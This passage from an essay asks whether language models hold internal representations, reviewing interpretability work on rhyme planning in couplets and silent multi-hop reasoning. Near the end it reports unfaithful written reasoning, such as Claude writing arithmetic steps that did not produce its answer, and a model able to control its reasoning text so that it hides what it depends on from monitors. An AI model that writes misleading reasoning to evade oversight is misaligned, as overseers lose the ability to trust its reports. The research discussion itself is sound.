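Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no claims about what the agent knows. The robot could meet the test with a table of eleven entries, one for each k from 0 to 10, with three entries reading "right arm" and eight reading "left arm". A researcher could recover 0.25 from the table, although no entry represents the lift's reliability and the robot looks up only one entry at a time. The word "contain" in the paper's other title fits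 this result better than "need", because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model.

A representationalist can object that a table for every goal would be impossibly large, since, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handles them all with limited memory must compute its answers from something more compact, and stored transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a memory limit that is not among the theorem's assumptions. The proof needs only a small selection of goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 50 questions about each, a table of 100,000 entries would hold all the revealing first actions.

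Anti-representationalists can therefore accept the theorem. A precedent is the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" is only a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues offer a different version in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), in which an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) describes this model as an observer's interpretation and "not an intrinsic representation". Van Gelder could agree that an engineer may describe Watt's governor in this way and still deny that the governor represents anything.

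Richens and colleagues' result is stronger, because their algorithm recovers the environment's actual probabilities and not just a convenient description of the agent. But it doesn't show that the agent has a world model under stricter definitions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires an internal belief about the state of the world, a way of updating it, and a simulator that the agent can use to imagine the effects of its actions. MuZero's search uses such a simulator, though it doesn't predict observations, while the robot with the table has no simulator at all.

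Intervening on the robot could show which kind of model it has. If it consults a stored estimate of the lift's reliability, changing that estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 should move the switch from k = 3 to k = 6 and make the robot more willing to wait for the lift when it could take the stairs. If it instead looks answers up in a table, changing one entry would alter only one answer. Richens and colleagues warn that using such consistent changes as evidence of a world model risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent will respond competently to the intervention. The warning is fair if researchers simply assume those responses, but in the Sokoban experiments Bush and colleagues measured how often the agent took the new route, which it could have failed to do.

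## Choosing a rhyme in advance: language models writing couplets

A language model outputs one token at a time, but the right token can depend on a word that comes later. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "a" or "an" before the noun. The probability of a next token equals the total probability of all continuations that begin with it. If "an accountant" has a probability of 0.7 and "a bookkeeper" 0.3, then "an" should get 0.7. A network might arrive at this number by using information about the coming noun, or it might only have learned which article tends to follow such phrases.

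Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for such information in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that promote "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often made the same mistake, but amplifying their weak "accountant" features fivefold made "an" much more likely.

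Rhyme extends the same problem over a whole line. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the line above and make sense in its own line, so a writer who ignores the ending until reaching it may find that no rhyming word fits. Rhyme also makes a clean test because researchers know in advance roughly where the constrained word will fall and which words would do. However, the rhyming sound is already in the input, at the end of the first line, so the only absent target is the particular word that will complete the rhyme.

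A model writing the second line of a couplet could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing that word early and writing towards it. Strictly speaking, the second method is only look-ahead, but the studies of verse call it planning.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

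The researchers expected the model to improvise, combining information about sound and meaning at the last word. They trained a substitute for part of the network, using 30 million features, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Many of the important ones were active at the line-break token, before the second line. Features for the rhyming sound, active at "it", activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word itself at the end of the second line.

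A trace through a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". They then suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at one token of the prompt after another, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

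A model could store a rhyme early and use it only to choose the last word, so the words in between matter as much as the last one for judging whether the model plans the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break also promoted features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to wording that led naturally to "habit".

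In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme, but both lines still make sense. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature carries information about the animal as well as the word.

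The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Outsiders can't repeat the work because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the study doesn't report how strong its interventions were.

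### A small model that improvises

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-part test for distinguishing planning from improvising.

- **Future-token encoding:** at some earlier position, the model has an active feature that promotes the later word.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing that feature changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

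The researchers classify a case as improvisation if a feature promotes the later word but affects it only at the last moment. They don't classify the case if suppressing the feature makes the output nonsensical or if the later word already appears in the prompt.

Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features passed both parts of the test. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. At that point the model combined features for sounds such as "et" with features for compulsion, which the phrase "had to grab" had activated. The rhyme is as good as Claude's, so a successful couplet is not evidence that a model planned it.

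The same model passed the test on some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and left the other 36 unclassified. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1". Because the test can detect planning in this model, its failure to find any in the couplet is more informative.

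It could still have missed a plan that the available features don't capture. Jacopin avoided this problem by replacing the model's entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem identical except for the last word of the line before. Gemma 2 2B then wrote 1,260 lines, of which 11 used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when Jacopin changed nothing. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4 per cent.

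Jacopin also tried to repeat the "green" experiment on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin describes Anthropic's finding as "not recovered" at this scale, and explicitly not as refuted.

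### Forward and backward planning in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divided planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model creates a state at an earlier position that encodes some property of a later word. In backward planning, it uses that state to choose the words in between. They measured both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

To test forward planning, researchers averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token. Steering the models this way at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Without steering, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing".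 Steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance, the earlier words were already leading to that rhyme. Every model did better than chance. Lines written under steering fit their new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines fit theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present even in models with a billion parameters.

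The evidence for forward planning is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The last word of the first line already contains the rhyming sound, so altering the model's state there is much like giving it a different first line. Any system that rhymes has to be sensitive to that word. The backward test is better evidence because it shows that the middle of the line suits the rhyme. But a model might achieve this by favouring, at each step, words that often lead to "-ight" words in general, without having selected a particular one.

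Choosing between two words with the same sound is a stricter test. Maar and colleagues gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and tried to steer them at the line break towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models. However, they used only one prompt and built the steering vectors from only a handful of examples.

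The researchers found a clearer case outside verse. Given a prompt in which there were seven keys and four were lost, Gemma3 27B normally writes that there "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. To test whether the "is" alone led to the "1", the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have altered something about the answer as well as the verb, although on most prompts it seldom changed the number.

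Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of backward planning in couplets. In the larger Qwen-3 models, they traced a mechanism that starts only partway through the second line, when features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, and attention heads copy the rhyming sound from there. When the researchers replaced that sound at its source, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, against a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the steered lines made the new rhyme no easier to complete than the original lines did. In a few couplets, features for a specific word became active slightly in advance, such as one for "night" before the phrase "in the night".

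The two studies disagree partly because they measured preparation differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the missing word, so the model had only the second line to go on. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, and its rhyme may have determined the answer regardless of how well the words in between led up to it. Their test could therefore easily miss slight preparation.

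### Readable in three families, used in one model

A model that chooses a rhyme before it begins the second line must do so by the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined that position in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. It tested separately whether information about the rhyme was present there and whether the model used it.

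Researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. Probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first words of the second line, and this advantage grew with size in all three model families. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the line break carries information specific to rhyme. But the researchers point out that attention may simply leave a trace of the first line's last word at the line break, and a probe could predict likely rhymes from that trace.

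They then took pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and replaced the activations at one token with those from the other line. The table shows how often the completed couplet took the other line's rhyme when they did this at every layer.

| Model | Replacing the last word's state (%) | Replacing the line break's state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
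| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the last word's influence in this model fell sharply around layer 30, while the line break's influence rose to a peak of 63 per cent at layer 33. They call this a handoff. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the last word kept its influence throughout.

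The researchers traced the handoff from the last word of the first line to the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, the three heads with the strongest link give at least 95 per cent of their attention to that last word. The researchers changed only the last word's state and recorded what the five heads would output at the line break. When they inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run, 57 per cent of the couplets changed rhyme, close to the 63 per cent peak. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the peak rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

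These heads explain how the rhyme reaches the line break, but they may carry only a sound. The experiment counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so copying "-ear" from the last word would be enough to succeed. In Claude, by contrast, the injected "green" was unrelated to the sound of the first line.

### Plans that firm up later

A model may also have only a vague idea of its ending at the start and settle on one as it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that this happens because a prompt usually comes from someone else. In their account, the probability of a whole response s to a prompt I is

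P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

where P(s) is the model's general expectation about responses and P(I | s) measures how well a response fits the prompt. Text written by a person fits many responses loosely, so the general expectation dominates at first. As the model's own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar to it and the plan settles.

The researchers tested this with numbers rather than verse. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights, and the researchers used regression to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Predictions were best for the next few tokens and quickly worsened further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence grew, until the activations accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

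In a second experiment, the models continued 64 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and later continued 64 numbers of their own. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the random draws and 9.4 after its own numbers. This benefit disappeared or reversed for Llama at some other averages, and Qwen showed no reliable difference at any of the seven averages tested.

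The height experiment is weak evidence of planning, because Yan and colleagues predicted later numbers but did not intervene on the activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the later numbers of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although that task needs no plan. The models in the height experiment always chose the most likely token, and if their guesses settled into a repeating pattern, that alone would make later numbers more predictable.

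If the account is right, a model's plan for a couplet should be weakest at the line break, because someone else supplied the first line and the model has not yet written any of the second. That would fit the late retrieval of the rhyme in Qwen-3, but nobody has tested whether the amount of verse a model has already written affects its planning.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains some of the differences. Within the Gemma-3 family, the line break has no influence on the rhyme at 12 billion parameters and a large one at 27 billion. But training or design must matter too, since the line break has no such influence in Llama-3.1-70B, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B at the line break. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them. Separate tokens might help, but they aren't enough, since the smaller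 Gemma-3 models also have them and don't use the line break.

Whether a model appears to plan also depends on which position is tested. Nearly every model does when tested at the last word of the first line, but almost none do at the line break. Even a model that uses the line break may not need it. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either position alone, and failed only when they blocked both.

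The injected features also differ. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a finished line back to the features that had contributed to it. The tools for this were not available for Jacopin's models, so Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a given word. Such features are likely to make a model say the word immediately, as happened with "around". This weakens the feature experiments as a test of Anthropic's result, but not the experiment that replaced the whole state.

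The studies set different standards for planning. Yan and colleagues count a model as planning if its later output can be predicted from earlier activations. Ma and Rui require that changing a state changes the rhyme, and Nainani and colleagues require that the words before the rhyme change too. Hanna and Ameisen require the model to produce words that make the intended ending more fitting. In the published examples, Claude's "rabbit" meets the stricter standards. For Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, but Maar and colleagues found that steering this model at the line break also produced lines that suited the new rhyme.

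### A signal the model does not use

In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but replacing that state leaves the rhyme unchanged. Because the state carries information without guiding behaviour, it is not a stand-in for the coming word. When Ma and Rui replaced the state of the first line's last word, the rhyme changed to match the replacement, even at a late layer. Information about the original sound could have reached the line break in the many layers before that, so this result suggests that the last word is not merely a backup for the line break's state.

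This finding covers only one position, so Llama might still form a stand-in for its last word partway through the second line, as Qwen-3 seems to do before "in the night". But the finding does mean that the probe's success isn't evidence that Llama chose its rhyme before starting the line.

Models that keep returning to the first line do something close to what Brooks recommended for robots. The rhyming sound stays in the text, where attention heads can fetch it when needed, so the model doesn't need an internal stand-in for it. Facchin's argument applies well here, because the surroundings supply the information that the task seemed to require in advance. Gemma-2-2B's "crunchy habit" shows that a rhyming couplet can look representation-hungry when it isn't.

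Claude's "rabbit" is harder to explain in this way. The first line mentions a carrot and contains the right sound, but neither "rabbit" nor "habit" appears in it. The model had states for both words before it wrote either, and changing those states changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. The "green" feature is also active when the model reads "green" in other texts, so it belongs to a general scheme of the kind Haugeland required. This overlap between reading a word and preparing to write it fits both sides' views in the dispute, as it does in Degenaar and Myin's account of imagery.

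Gemma-3-27B lies between these cases. Its state at the line break influences the rhyme, but the evidence that this state represents a particular word comes mainly from the small experiment with "night" and "light". Researchers could test this by swapping the states for two words that rhyme with each other, across many poems, and checking whether the middle of the line changes to suit the new word. The model's weights are public, so they could do this without Anthropic's help.

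## Two-step questions answered silently and in writing

Working out the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A language model that replies "Austin" in a single forward pass may have represented Texas internally as an intermediate step. Or it may have learned from its training text that "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together, and answered without using Texas.

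Researchers call each recalled fact a hop, so this is a two-hop question. They call the unmentioned item in the middle, here Texas, the bridge. Dallas, Austin and Texas are all absent targets for a language model, because it receives no signal from any of them. But the prompt contains the name "Dallas" and the reply contains "Austin", while a model that answers at once neither reads nor writes "Texas". It therefore can't get "Texas" from the question the way it can get the sound of a rhyme from the line above.

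### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They traced two routes to this answer through the substitute network. On the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together promoted "Austin". On the shorter route, the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly.

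The researchers labelled these groups of features and then suppressed the groups one at a time in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to work out which state is meant separately from what the prompt asks about it.

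Swapping features gave stronger evidence. On a matching prompt about Oakland, the researchers found California features in the place where the Dallas prompt had Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a response tied only to that word would not have changed. The researchers also swapped in places that are not US states. Some of these swaps required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the later features work best with the kind of place they usually receive.

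The Texas state does more than the arms of Watt's governor. It carries information about something missing from the input, later features use it, and replacing it changes the answer as predicted. Because California can take its place, it also belongs to a general scheme of the kind Haugeland required. But Claude also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so it uses a heuristic alongside the stand-in for Texas. Both lead to Austin here, so the right answer alone can't show which of them mattered. Lindsey and colleagues offer such cases as proof that a mechanism exists in this model, not as a measure of how often the model uses it.

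### Earlier searches for the bridge

The Dallas experiment followed several attempts to find out whether models combine facts. Press and colleagues measured a "compositionality gap", the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers the two underlying questions correctly, and found a large gap in several models. In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tested whether models could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, and found that success varied widely by subject.

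*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) followed this up and found that models often identified the bridge but then failed to use it, according to a summary in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). The order of a network's layers could explain this. When asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a network might recall John Lennon only in its twentieth layer, while the fact about his wife is stored in its tenth. By then, the computation has already passed the layer where it could have retrieved that fact.

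A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without combining the two facts. One test question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, just because Johansson is American. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models then combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. Texts contain much more about each country than about each year as such, so models may have had more practice at recalling facts from a country's name.

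### Russ, Hay and the town of Showing

Checking everything a commercial model has read is nearly impossible, so Balesni and colleagues invented facts and taught them to models. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a town called Showing. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

There were 693 such trios. To teach the models how to combine facts, the researchers included both single facts and the two-hop question in the training data for 450 of them, with one answer that gave Hay's name first and one that gave only the town. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, in 30 wordings each, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They ran the experiment on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

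All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models that could be checked more closely gave the right town about the same probability as a town picked at random from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues then tested the explanation based on the order of the layers. If order were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50 per cent. They also forced the right order in Llama by training the marriages into its lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but it still failed. In another version, they rewarded the model for having a state partway through the pass that matched the spouse's name. The model learned to do this for the trios in its training data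 but not for new ones.

The model did do better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. In the first case, the model may not have used a bridge, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing lets it associate the two directly. In the second, attention heads can read both facts from the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall either.

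The clearest success came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers trained Llama on the fact that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked it who created her favourite language. Because she is fictional, no existing text could have linked her to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. It therefore combined the facts in about a third of the cases where it could recall both.

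Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because the bridge has to play two roles. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns a state that leads to writing "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from the state produced by reading "Hay". These two states may differ, and writing the name down and reading it again would convert the first into the second. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the model succeeds when just one of the facts is real, which the researchers say surprised them. Perhaps the original training included so many sentences about Scala that the model learned to recall facts about Scala from many different states.

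In Yetman's terms, the state for Hay may carry the right information in a form that later layers can't exploit. A model can therefore have learned both facts and have a state for the bridge, but still lack a stand-in that guides its answer.

### How many hops fit into one forward pass

Small models still do poorly on two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared several designs with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Every model was right at least 99.1 per cent of the time when asked for a birth year it had learned directly. When the year depended on a second person who was not the subject of the question, most models did little better than guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent.

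In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, as one would expect if each hop needs the result of the previous one. The amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

The largest commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions join unrelated facts, so existing text is unlikely to contain answers to them, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

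| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Many of these questions have a number as their bridge, like the questions with years that models failed in Yang and colleagues' test. The two sets of questions are too different to compare exactly, but Gemini's 60 per cent suggests that models have improved on such questions. Users can't turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and acknowledges a small chance that some of it went undetected.

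The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 depended partly on filler. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two hops and from 18 to 34 per cent on three. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or the elements, so the improvement must come from what the network computes while it processes them. Filler gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but no more layers. It also helped substantially with questions that ask for the sum of several unrelated facts, which the network can recall in parallel. Models were better at adding up a given number of facts than at following the same number of hops.

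The newest measurements, from September 2026, are of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts that required an immediate answer and ran each at least 20 times. Several started from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the chemical element with the resulting atomic number. These prompts differed in how directly they identified the city: the shortest named Belgrade, while the others described it as the capital furthest downstream on the Danube, on the longest river through Ulm, or on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace.

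| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

The table counts each fact or operation as one hop. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These results are informal, and repeating one question 50 times shows only how reliably a model answers that question. A guess could also sometimes succeed, since most surnames have between four and ten letters. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and its accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, which fits a model that works through the steps.

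Astra's design may explain part of the difference. It is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. That would remove the obstacle in the *Imagine* example, because a network that recalled Lennon late in the first loop could look up his wife in the second. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead credits Astra's greater intelligence. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping adds hidden computation just as extra layers would, so a larger model without loops might show the same effect.

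These scores measure only behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether Astra has an internal state for the Danube between reading "Ulm" and answering, as Claude has one for Texas.

### What writing a step adds

Suppose eight lockers each contain a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 1 contains a 5, locker 5 a 2, locker 2 a 7, locker 7 a 3, locker 3 an 8 and locker 8 a 4. A network has to start at locker 1, follow the slips six times and name the locker it reaches. It has four layers, and each layer can follow one slip.

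In one forward pass, the network uses all four layers to get from locker 1 to 5, 2, 7 and then 3. The answer is 4, two lockers further on. If the network writes down "3", the next pass starts with that number in its input and can use all four layers again. It opens lockers 3 and 8 and answers "4". The same network could follow a chain of any length by writing down every fourth locker.

A network that answers without writing out its steps can follow only a limited number of them in sequence, however many layers it has. On some tasks it can shorten the sequence by doing several parts at the same time, but this doesn't remove the limit. Theorists have proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can handle for inputs of any length. Writing out steps extends the range of problems it can solve. Balesni and colleagues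 caution that nobody knows how much the limit matters in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

Models can answer many questions without writing out intermediate steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models to very short answers and found that they still scored between 68 and 95 per cent on two tests that mostly require knowledge. The reasoning a model does within each pass also still matters when it writes out its steps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that manages two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as far, with the same amount of text, as one that manages a single hop.

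Long written chains can also fail. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) argues that reasoning also collapses because mechanisms inside the model increasingly compete with one another as the number of hops grows.

Models that can check and correct their written work do much better than this calculation suggests, and can carry out very long inferences. By late 2026 they had helped prove famous open conjectures. In November, for instance, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified it as correct.

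### Whether the written steps determine the answer

A model that writes out steps might use them to reach its answer, or it might reach the answer some other way. The results on the invented facts about Russ and Hay are good evidence that written steps sometimes affect the answer. The models answered well when they wrote out the steps but only at chance when they didn't, so the written name must have supplied something they could not otherwise use.

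Anthropic's research on Claude also includes a case of the opposite kind. In an arithmetic example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's 2025 summary of that research, Claude first settled on the number that the calculation should produce and then wrote steps that appeared to produce it. A reader commenting on the summary compared this example with the rhyming couplets. Balesni and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also found written reasoning to be an unreliable guide to what causes a model's answer.

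Written steps probably matter when the model couldn't have answered without them. A model that can recall a fact in one pass doesn't need to write a paragraph first, but one that has to follow a chain too long for its depth must write something down. Even then, the text may omit part of the work. Astra could leave four steps of a chain unwritten and still answer correctly.

A direct test would be to alter one written step and check whether the answer changes to match. If a researcher changed "Hay" to another character's name after the model had written it, a model that used the text should name that character's birthplace. *Tracing causal structure in LLM-generated text*, an informal experiment with a small Qwen model, instead estimated how much each word of the written reasoning had contributed to later words. The resulting diagram looked like a chain of reasoning. But these estimates, like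 a trace through a substitute network, are indirect evidence, and only changing the text itself would confirm them.

The answer matters in practice because developers read their models' written reasoning to check for unwanted behaviour. When The Information reported in 2026 that Astra used looping, safety researchers worried that more of its reasoning would become unreadable. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping for this reason. The same year, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 was among the best it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning. Such a model could write steps that differ from the ones it depends on, although this ability is not evidence that it usually does.

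### Text as outside support

Written reasoning seems to support the anti-representationalists. Facchin argues that an agent's surroundings often supply information that a task seems to require inside the agent, and text a model has written becomes part of its surroundings. After writing "Hay", the model no longer needs an inner state to keep the name available. Each step can be a learned response to words already present, so a chain of these responses can answer a question about something absent even though each response only has to produce the next word. The models in Balesni and colleagues' first experiment seem to have worked this way, since they could make each hop but couldn't join two of them internally.

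The goal also remains available to a language model at every step, because the question stays in its input. Facchin's example of Benedetta lacked this, since no sign in the airport displayed her wish to see the cathedral.

Facchin also points out that Clark himself later stressed how outside props can make inner representations redundant, although Clark did not conclude that people have none. Signs and words still need interpreting. Facchin sets aside how agents do this, but adds that inner representations wouldn't solve the problem of selecting the right information, because something would then have to select the right inner representation. In a language model, attention heads do much of the selecting, and we can describe the numbers they compute without mentioning what any of those numbers are about.

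But Benedetta's signs were there before she landed, whereas "Hay" was nowhere in the prompt until the model wrote it. The model must have stored information about the marriage in some form during training, presumably in its weights, and used it to produce the name. Facchin's argument therefore explains how a model can hold on to an intermediate result, but not where the result came from. Facchin could reply that fixed weights are not representations, as in the case of the sonar network. The remaining, smaller disagreement is about whether a lasting disposition to write "Hay" after "Russ is married to" counts as an inner stand-in for Hay. By the standard used for the other networks it does not, because it is a response to words the model is reading.

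Silent answers are harder for this view to explain. In one of Greenblatt's experiments, the prompt contained complete tables of the facts for every hop, repeated several times. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-hop questions. This is the situation Facchin describes, in which the surroundings supply every fact. But the model still had to use the first table to work out which entry in the second was relevant, without writing it down. Unless the model found a shortcut, something in its activations must have connected the two tables. The Dallas experiment shows what such a connection can look like.

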